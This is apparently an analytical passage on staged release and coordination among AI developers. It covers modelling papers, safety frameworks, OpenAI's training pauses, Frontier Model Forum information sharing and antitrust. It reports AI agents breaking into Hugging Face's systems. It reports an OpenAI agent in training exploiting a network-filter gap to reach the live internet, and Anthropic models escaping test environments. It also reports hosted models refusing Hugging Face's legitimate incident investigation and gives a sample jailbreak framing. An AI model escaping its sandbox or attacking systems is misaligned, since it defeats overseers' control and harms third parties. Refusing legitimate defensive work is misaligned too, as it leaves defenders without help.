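The formula covers only the defenders whom the developer selects. Other defenders have to find a substitute, as adversaries do, and may take longer. Commey's baseline rates for finding one are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. At those rates, 61 per cent of the adversaries and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after a year of restriction. An open release at that point would therefore give new capability to a larger share of the defenders than of the adversaries.

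The result depends on who has the better substitutes for the model. If adversaries' rate were 0.2 and defenders' 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. The result can also reverse if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunists usually have even less access to substitutes, so release can give them almost the full benefit of the model.

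Such a restriction hindered Hugging Face in July 2026, when hosted models refused to help it investigate the break-in to its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff wanted to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions. This meant submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face did not name the providers, but Fortune (2026) described the model as coming from a leading US company.

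The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. The stolen credentials in the log never left the company. GLM-5.2 had performed best in AISI's study of the lag, so its release both shortened defenders' head start and gave one defender a tool it needed.

Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident. That is easier for a company whose business is distributing AI models than for a hospital. Commey suggests that providers instead give identified investigators emergency access, with isolated workspaces and logs that reveal tampering. The case does not show how often hosted models refuse legitimate work, or whether GLM-5.2 did the analysis better than a hosted model would have without the refusals.

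Commey compares four release policies by giving each a welfare score that combines its benefits, misuse and irreversible losses over time. Commey then recalculates the scores under 2,048 combinations of assumptions, varying 13 inputs such as the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of defenders.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled access, with no public release | −1.459 | 18.3% |
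| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Immediate open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they are wide. Its share also rises from 2.5 per cent where opportunistic misuse is least common to 38.2 per cent where it is most common. Many results are close, and 118 of the 642 wins for the defenders-first policy are near ties. At the baseline, that policy works best with a window of 1.72 years, but the model capped the window at two years, and Commey warns against treating that length as a recommendation.

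The comparison also omits staged release without published weights. Its defenders-first option ends with the developer publishing the weights, whereas Anthropic followed its restricted release with a hosted model that it could still monitor. A developer that never publishes weights avoids much of the irreversible loss in Commey's calculation, so the calculation may undervalue Anthropic's kind of staging.

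### Liability, racing and common rules

Landolt and colleagues are more optimistic about head starts. In their model, a laboratory decides how many weeks defenders will have a new AI model before attackers do. The two sides then race over each software flaw. Defenders have to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while attackers need only a working exploit. Giving Mythos Preview to both sides at once produces an attack frequency of 0.34. The best policy, a 24-week head start for defenders, lowers it to 0.27.

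That result assumes that attackers stay one generation behind until the laboratory releases its model, with no rival publishing a substitute and no one stealing the weights. But 24 weeks is about 5.5 months, and AISI's figure for the lag suggests that an open-weight equivalent could be available by then. A common rule would have to create the conditions that the result assumes. The inputs are also uncertain, because a panel of AI-simulated experts estimated how quickly each side would complete its steps. When the two sides compete over one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks.

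A head start can also go to waste if defenders have little reason to use it. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, studies a bank and an attacker that both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs whatever it finds, and the attacker needs only one flaw to break in. Early access gives the bank time before the attacker can start, and liability for harm determines how hard the bank works during that time.

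Making the bank pay for all the harm is not always best. An attacker who expects repairs will hurry, so the bank may spend more on extra defence than the defence saves. A longer window strengthens the case for higher liability, and a long enough one justifies full liability. However, the cost of delaying everyone else can make a shorter window with partial liability the better choice. Gans concludes that policymakers should choose the window and the level of liability together. Depending on the costs, the best combination can involve withholding the model, staging it or releasing it at once. The analysis covers a bank and an attacker rather than competing AI developers, so it provides no estimate of what a rule binding every developer would add. It suggests that a common waiting period would achieve less if the organisations with early access faced no consequences for leaving flaws unrepaired.

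*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models competition between two firms that each decide whether to deploy a possibly unsafe product now or test it privately and wait. The first to deploy wins a larger share of the market, which can push both to deploy too early even if they would earn more by both waiting. But if the two products carry similar risks, each firm may hold back so that the other discovers the problems first. Choi and colleagues favour liability rules that make firms bear enough of the harm, and direct regulation where the advantage of being first is too strong for liability to work. They assume that a firm can withdraw a product once it proves unsafe, so their analysis doesn't cover open-weight models.

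*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes the strongest case for a common rule. It models three laboratories competing to develop AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each chooses how much of its computing to spend on making its AI more capable. Reaching that goal early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three. If the laboratories race, they take 18 months and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6 per cent.

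The laboratories race because each bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates and keeps all the advantage of arriving first. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard $H$, which implies a catastrophe probability of $1-e^{-H}$. A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the month lowers $H$ by at least

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi.$$

Here $N$ is the number of laboratories, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ the advantage from each month's lead, and $\pi$ the prize's share of the total value at stake. With Gan's values, the threshold is about 0.083. Under the common rule, it falls to $r$, or 0.0025, because no laboratory gains a lead when they all slow down together.

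One laboratory acting alone achieves much less. If it cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, achieving 27 per cent of the reduction that the common rule would bring. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026 in which six companies promised safety controls and audits but set no limit on how fast they develop AI.

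Gan's assumptions of a 75 per cent risk and an 18-month race come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the initial risk were 25 per cent, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent, a much smaller absolute reduction. The 69-month path is also extreme, since laboratories would spend only 0.06 per cent of their computing on capability research. If the rule could delay laboratories by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 47 per cent.

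Gan studies the speed of research and the danger of losing control of AI, so the 27 per cent figure does not directly apply to a developer that delays a release to prevent misuse. The incentive is similar, though, because a developer that waits alone loses customers to rivals and prevents only part of the harm. The two problems differ most in the effect of openness. Gan finds that if all laboratories published their findings immediately, they would slow to the common pace without a rule, since none could get ahead. In staged deployment, publishing the weights immediately would end the head start. Gan also leaves foreign rivals out of the model, although they could use anything the laboratories published.

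## Shared capability thresholds in the Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises from May 2024, are the closest AI developers have come to a common rule on dangerous models. The British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul that 16 companies had agreed to them. Each company promised to decide in advance how dangerous a model would have to be before it needed extra protection. If every developer set the same threshold and kept to it, none would lose customers by being careful.

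### What the companies promised in Seoul

The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), required each framework to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds, check how close its models were to them and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If no protection was good enough, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

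Each company that signed the Seoul commitments set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government where appropriate, and could later change its approach if it explained the change publicly. The commitments created no inspector and no penalty. A company only had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking its work.

The promises also cover only frontier models, defined as those that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A developer a few months behind may therefore fall outside them, even if its model has passed the level at which the leaders restricted theirs. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind in AISI's hacking tests, so its maker could argue that the promises did not apply to it. Companies also promise strong security only for unreleased weights, and a company may publish the weights of any model that stays below the company's own threshold.

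The law firm Freshfields noted that 27 countries and the European Union made a parallel promise at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds before the French summit, and that China was not among them.

### Who signed and who published a framework

Nine of the first 16 signatories were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, and Zhipu AI from China. The American companies Magic and NVIDIA and the Chinese companies 01.AI and MiniMax joined later.

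By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count as frameworks for severe risks. The list shows no documents from the other six, which are Mistral, Inflection, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies. These six were by then about ten months past the deadline.

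By December 2025, Zhipu (now Z.ai), the maker of GLM-5.2, had not produced the safety framework it promised in the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi K3, never signed them. The commitments therefore had the least effect on the developers most likely to end an American company's head start.

### The same danger under five policies

METR compared the 12 frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). It found that nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting a release, and eight had conditions for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

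The frameworks resemble each other most in biology. The table below uses the thresholds METR quotes for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and the current documents from Google and Meta. Anthropic and Meta have revised their frameworks since METR quoted them.

| Company | Level of ability that triggers action | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (threshold from 2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons and use them. A higher level covers substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. | Stronger safeguards and security. Until February 2026, a pause if these were not ready. |
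| OpenAI (2025) | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help. | High: safeguards before release and security during development. Critical: safeguards during development too. |
| Google (2026) | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to cause additional severe harm. A lower level covers significant harm. | Review of the remaining risk before outside release, with a written safety case at the upper level, and a recommended level of security. |
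| Meta (threshold from its first framework) | Helps small groups with low or moderate skill succeed at complex laboratory work. Other levels cover skilled groups and new agents. | Safeguards that Meta has put in place and validated before it deploys or develops the model. |
| xAI (2025) | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted questions. | Fewer such answers before release. |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all concerned that a person with modest training could use a model to make a known weapon. A model that could guide a biology student through the whole process would probably reach a capability threshold at all four companies.

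The companies would be less likely to agree about a model that lets an expert design a new pathogen but hardly helps a beginner. OpenAI would class it as Critical and require safeguards while training continued. Google's level concerns actors with low to medium resources, so help to a well-equipped laboratory might not count. Anthropic's higher level concerned state programmes with teams of experts, so a model that helped one expert working alone might not have reached it.

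xAI's number measures how the model behaves, whereas the other companies start from what it is able to do. A model with dangerous knowledge that refused 97 out of 100 restricted requests would meet xAI's standard. OpenAI would still class it as High and then ask whether a determined attacker could get round the refusals. A refusal rate also means little for an open-weight model, because users can remove trained refusals. xAI left itself room even on its own terms, since its framework describes procedures that it "may utilize".

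The companies also measure a model's help against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Those fixed baselines stop the threshold from rising each time someone releases a stronger model. Meta's first framework counted only threats that a model would "uniquely enable", so the company could have discounted anything a rival's model already made possible. Its current *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is stricter because it covers any model that would "substantially contribute" to a threat.

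The required responses to hacking capabilities also differ. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Its framework therefore required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned to release the model. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model that crosses it needs adequate security for its weights, but Google requires safeguards against misuse only before outside release. With the same test result, Google would have had to do less than OpenAI while the model was still in training.

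Companies seldom withhold a model because it crosses a threshold. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached its "high risk" level in both biology and cybersecurity. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), the company added several layers of safeguards, judged that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower" and released the model. Meta followed its own procedure, under which its Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk makes the final decision.

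### Adjustment clauses

Some companies' safety frameworks include an adjustment clause, which lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a comparable model without them.

When Google decides whether a model is safe enough to release, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of similar public models. If those models have few safeguards, Google reasons that "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It may also accept weaker security for its model weights if comparable public models have weaker security, or if it judges the benefits of publishing the weights to outweigh the risks. It believes its security recommendations "will only be effective if the entire frontier AI field applies them". For models that can greatly speed up AI research, Google does not list rivals' releases as a reason to accept weaker deployment safeguards.

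OpenAI's clause has more conditions. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

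The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". When Anthropic introduced the appendix in February, it promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in second place could therefore continue development on the grounds that pausing would not stop the leader.

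The case for such clauses is good when the rival's model is equally capable and open-weight. Attackers then already have a substitute, so a second company that restricts its own model delays only customers who can't run the open one. It also loses income it could have spent on safety research.

The objection is that one careless developer can free all the others from their promises. In the earlier example, six developers each have an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, so the chance that at least one releases the capability without safeguards is $1-0.9^6$, or 47 per cent. The expected number of unprotected models is 0.6 if the others keep their safeguards regardless, but $6 \times 0.47$, or about 2.8, if they all drop theirs as soon as one does.

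Those extra models matter most when the first careless release is hosted, because its developer could still repair the safeguards, or a government could order it to, and the capability would become scarce again. That is much harder once five other companies have followed. Yet Google's and OpenAI's clauses cover both hosted and open-weight releases. A clause that applied only to open-weight releases of equally capable models would keep most of the argument for adjustment and remove much of the danger.

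Each company also judges for itself whether a rival's model is comparable. In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of GPT-5.5, but the ranges of its estimates overlapped. A company could have cited the overlap to justify releasing its model or the gap to justify waiting. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview restricted for nearly seven weeks after GPT-5.5 went on general sale, so a rival's release does not automatically lead a company to relax its restrictions.

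### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had made a firmer promise in its first policy, from September 2023, which linked each level of capability to a set of required protections. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the central commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the promise covered release as well as development.

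On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed it. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reported the company's explanation that the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that Anthropic had hoped for. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

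The new policy separates what Anthropic will do from what it recommends to the industry. It also introduces a safety roadmap and risk reports, with provisions for outside review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had replaced hard limits with arguments that it itself finds reasonable. But he thought it more honest to withdraw a promise openly than to break it later or change it just before a release.

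Anthropic's reasoning is stronger for training than for release, because a company that stops training falls behind and has less influence over what the leaders do, while one that delays a release can keep working on its next model. The new policy still allowed restraint, since Anthropic announced its restrictions on Mythos Preview only six weeks after it dropped the pause promise. But the policy left restraint to Anthropic's discretion, which gives rivals less reason to expect it and less reason to wait themselves.

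The old promise had also served as an example for others. Anthropic was one of the eight companies that METR credited with conditions for halting development, and Meta has since softened its wording. Meta's first framework included the words "we will stop development" for a critical risk that Meta could not reduce. In the second framework, the same sentence refers only to a table of measures, although Meta still makes further development depend on working safeguards.

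Anthropic's change became a public issue again around the company's IPO. On 18 November 2026, the day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning about the dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

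Anthropic did weaken its pledge in February, but "quietly" is a poor description, since Anthropic (2026) announced the new version on its website and published the full text. The breadth of the list of signatories also limits what one can infer from it. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that they included Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. The president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed too. People with such different aims can agree that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved without agreeing on what any company should do. The statement proposes no threshold for Anthropic or its rivals to adopt.

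### OpenAI pauses on its own

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models twice in 2026. The first time was after OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An agent is a model that takes actions, such as running programs or browsing the web, with little supervision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the break-in and Astra's test results. The slowdown included a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for completing tasks.

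OpenAI also introduced automatic monitoring of its training runs. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and they must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing cost of monitoring at 20 per cent during development, and a rival that skips monitoring saves that money as well as time.

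The second pause followed an incident on 20 September. An agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It later halted all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any other use involving tools, and announced the pause on 25 September. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause ended on 1 October. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services ran throughout.

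No rival is known to have matched OpenAI's pause. Anthropic came closest, in response to its own models breaking out of test environments and reaching real companies' systems. The Chinese business newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training. These steps stopped less work than OpenAI's pause did.

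The heads of both companies had called for a general slowdown. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Donald Trump had ruled out a slowdown that week, saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

OpenAI's two pauses are weak evidence against the view that a company would lose too much by stopping alone, because each lasted about two weeks or less and OpenAI lost no existing customers as a result. They are little help in predicting whether a company would hold back a finished product for six months while rivals sold theirs.

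### Whether the companies keep their promises

The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest to check, and 8 of the 20 signatories had not clearly fulfilled it by December 2025. Checking whether the other 12 follow their frameworks is much harder.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent assessment, scored the 12 frameworks. The median score was about 18 per cent, and a company that adopted every leading practice already used by its peers would score 54 per cent. The assessment attributes the low scores to vague commitments, which make it hard to predict what a company will decide or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. The scores measure the quality of the documents, and a company with a poor document may still behave carefully. But the comparison suggests that companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying each other,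 without new research.

The trend in 2026 was not encouraging. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered a report that summer criticising the industry. Mistral replied that the report's approach penalised open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The second objection is a fair criticism of how companies set thresholds now. But Mistral's reply does not address customers who want no safety controls, and Mistral had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by December 2025.

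OpenAI's September incident is better evidence than most because the company disclosed a failure that outsiders might never have discovered. Its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and staff took up the case three minutes later. But OpenAI had been relying on a safety argument that contained a false assumption, which shows why a company's own judgement that it has met its threshold is not enough.

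### What a common threshold would require

A common threshold would require every developer to use the same test, trigger and response, with an outsider checking the results. Current company frameworks describe some of the same biological dangers, but each company chooses its own tests and judges its own results. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for measurable risk levels but leaves each company to define them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) gives guidance on hacking, also for companies to apply themselves.

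The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, could serve as a shared test. Suppose AISI ran every new model through it ten times, with safeguards off and the same limit on how much text each model could process, and published the score. If a model completed the attack three times or more, its developer would offer it only to vetted defenders for six months and would not publish the weights. The first version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 each completed 3 of 10 runs, so this rule would have applied to both. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, but OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale.

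AISI's first figure for GPT-5.5 was 2 of 10, which would not have triggered the rule. A model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would succeed at least three times in ten runs only about 62 per cent of the time. A developer whose model scored near the threshold would have good reason to dispute the sample, so the testers would need many more runs and several different tasks. They would also have to replace the tasks as models improved and prevent developers from training on them.

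Agreeing on how to respond may be harder than agreeing on what to test. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts widely agreed that training compute should not be the only measure of unacceptable risk, but they did not agree on what companies should do once a model crosses a threshold. Some proposals would have all developers pause together, while the existing frameworks mostly let a company continue once it has added safeguards.

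The rule would also have to apply to any model that reached the trigger, even one far behind the leaders. If the rule used the Seoul definition of a frontier model, a developer a few months behind could publish the weights of a model equivalent to Mythos Preview without breaking any promise.

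## The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement

Developers with no common threshold can still warn each other about the dangers they find. Six of them have had an agreement to do so since March 2025 through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that its members were those four companies, Amazon and Meta (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). All six had joined the agreement, which he described as voluntary.

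All six members are American, and all had published a safety framework by December 2025. The Forum therefore brings together companies that were already doing more on safety than most. Mistral and the Chinese developers of open-weight models are not members.

### What members may share

The Forum set out three categories of information in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

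- Vulnerabilities are flaws that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or make it malfunction. An example would be a jailbreak that gets a model to write an exploit by presenting the request as part of a novel.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model without permission or to tamper with it. A member might pass on the internet addresses that a group used when it tried to steal model weights.
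- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or acting without human control. A member might report that its newest model had completed a simulated attack that no earlier model could finish.

None of the agreement's three categories of information covers release dates, although a company planning a staged deployment would badly want to know when its rivals will release a similar model.

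### How a finding reaches the other members

Suppose Anthropic discovers a new jailbreak. The agreement is voluntary, so Anthropic first decides whether to share it. If the jailbreak fits one of the agreement's categories, Anthropic can send it confidentially through a system the Forum built to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. Another member can then try the jailbreak on its own model and fix any weakness it finds.

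Members that receive the jailbreak may use it only for the nine purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). All nine concern safety or security, and they include testing models, improving safeguards, detecting intruders and revising internal safety policies. If a report revealed how Anthropic had made its model better at programming, a rival member would not be allowed to use that to improve its own product.

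Before the members signed the agreement, the Forum tried a simpler arrangement. It helped notify researchers at the other companies about material that two companies were publishing anyway: several jailbreaks from Anthropic, and reports from OpenAI on people misusing its models.

The later exchanges are harder to follow because the Forum has not published the text of the agreement. *FMF Information Sharing*, its standing page on the subject, lists three publications, none of which covers how quickly a warning reaches members, whether every member receives it or what happens to a member that misuses it. In slides for a May 2026 workshop held by NIST (2026), the US standards agency, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory incident reporting. It worries that companies would share less through its channel if each warning could trigger a report to a regulator.

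### What members are known to have shared

The Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026) that members had shared information of the kinds the agreement covers, but it gave only a few examples.

| Category | What members may share | What the public record shows they shared |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data and other ways round safeguards | Security flaws and collections of jailbreaks |
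| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and technical signs of an attack | Signs of distillation, according to unnamed sources |
| Capabilities of concern | Dangerous abilities in weapons, hacking and autonomy | No specific example |

The Forum has also used shared information to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from either a defender or an attacker, such as a question about how to exploit a known flaw. The guidance could make safeguards more consistent between companies, so a user refused by one developer would be less likely to get an answer from another.

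The Forum says the first year led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Outsiders can't check this, because the Forum did not name any model that became safer or say how many warnings members shared. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, since a public list would help attackers, but it could publish how many reports members exchanged and how long repairs took without revealing the jailbreaks. Anthropic published similar figures for Project Glasswing, even though some were embarrassing.

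### Warnings about distillation

The best-known use of the channel became public on 6 April 2026, the day before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, based on unnamed sources, that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that were distilling their models in breach of their terms of service.

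Sharing helps because each company sees only its own traffic. A team that wants to train a model on Claude's answers might open hundreds of accounts and send similar questions from all of them. If Anthropic closes the accounts, the team can move to ChatGPT or Gemini. A warning from Anthropic would let OpenAI and Google look for the same payment details or pattern of questions before the team had collected many answers. The Forum has published no figures on how many accounts its members have closed after such warnings.

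Meserole gave Congress two safety reasons for stopping distillation. A foreign rival can use it to build stronger models, which hackers working for its government can use against the United States. Distillation also copies a model's abilities without its safeguards, so if the rival publishes the weights, criminals of all kinds can use the model.

The companies also have a commercial motive, because a distilled copy can compete with the original at a lower price. They would want to prevent that even if the model were harmless. Closing a copier's account protects both public safety and the company's revenue, so the two motives are hard to separate. The safety argument is strongest when the copied ability is dangerous and the copier is likely to release it without safeguards. It is much weaker for ordinary writing or programming, where the warnings mainly protect the members' market.

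Even effective warnings would probably lengthen defenders' head start only a little. In Commey's illustrative model, sophisticated attackers find a substitute at a total rate of 0.95 a year, so the average wait is 12.6 months. If distillation accounted for a quarter of that rate and the Forum's warnings halved distillation's contribution, the total would fall to 0.83 and the average wait would rise to 14.4 months. Nobody knows the true share, but distillation is only one of several ways to get a capability.

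### No duty to delay, and little for outsiders

The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement describe no obligation for members to delay or restrict a release. A member that learns of a dangerous capability may test its own model for it and decide to delay its release, or it may do nothing.

The agreement does little to constrain releases. Anthropic and OpenAI were both members in spring 2026, when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale about 16 days later. Neither company has disclosed whether Anthropic briefed the other members on what its model could do, but even a full briefing would have left OpenAI free to go ahead.

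The agreement can still help staged deployment, though more modestly. Once a company offers a restricted model to the public, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, defenders' head start depends on the model's safeguards. A jailbreak that works on one hosted model may work on several, so an early warning can keep several models' restrictions intact. Such warnings are much less useful for open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

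Non-members receive the Forum's public reports and guidance. In February 2026 the Forum planned to trial sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working to expand the arrangement. Until a developer joins such a trial, it is not entitled to a warning, even if six competitors know of a jailbreak that also works on its model. Organisations that AI systems attack are not entitled to one either if they are outside the arrangement. Hugging Face was not a member when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

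Admitting everyone would create other problems. Each new recipient could leak the jailbreaks, and some of the excluded developers are suspected of the distillation that members warn each other about. Sharing with a foreign company may also raise questions under export control law. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on export controls, antitrust law and, in particular, distillation. A bipartisan bill would address the need for guidance on distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

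### Why competitors need legal cover

US antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing whether an agreement harms competition more than it promotes it. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses.

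Telling a rival about a jailbreak carries little antitrust risk, because both companies can go on selling as much as before and their customers get safer products. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal antitrust enforcers, advised that properly designed exchanges of cybersecurity information were unlikely to cause antitrust problems. The risk grows if the companies discuss prices or release dates, or if they act together on what they learn. If one company warns the others about a suspicious account, each can still decide for itself whether to close it, but a joint decision to refuse the customer could look like a boycott.

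An agreement to delay a product is far riskier legally than an agreement to share information. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed in April 2026 that neither would sell a model as good at hacking as GPT-5.5 for six months. Customers would have gone without GPT-5.5 until October, and neither company would have had to worry about losing them to the other. A court might see this as two large competitors restricting supply.

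A safety motive would not necessarily protect the Forum's members from antitrust liability. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional body's ban on competitive bidding, despite the engineers' argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a possible obstacle to weighing AI safety against lost competition.

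On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. The heads of OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four AI subscribers sued all four companies in California over the alleged agreement, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs want to represent subscribers nationwide and argue that a slower pace would reduce the value of what customers pay for. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

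Public statements of support are weak evidence of a binding deal, especially if they set no dates or limits. But the suit shows that companies can face legal costs just for discussing a joint slowdown in public. Amodei had anticipated this problem and wrote that it would help if the US government mediated such discussions or "at least" enabled them.

### The dispute over an exemption

Proposals to change antitrust law differ in how much cooperation they would protect. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supported a bill to stop the law from deterring legitimate work on AI security risks. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. The companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption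 that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

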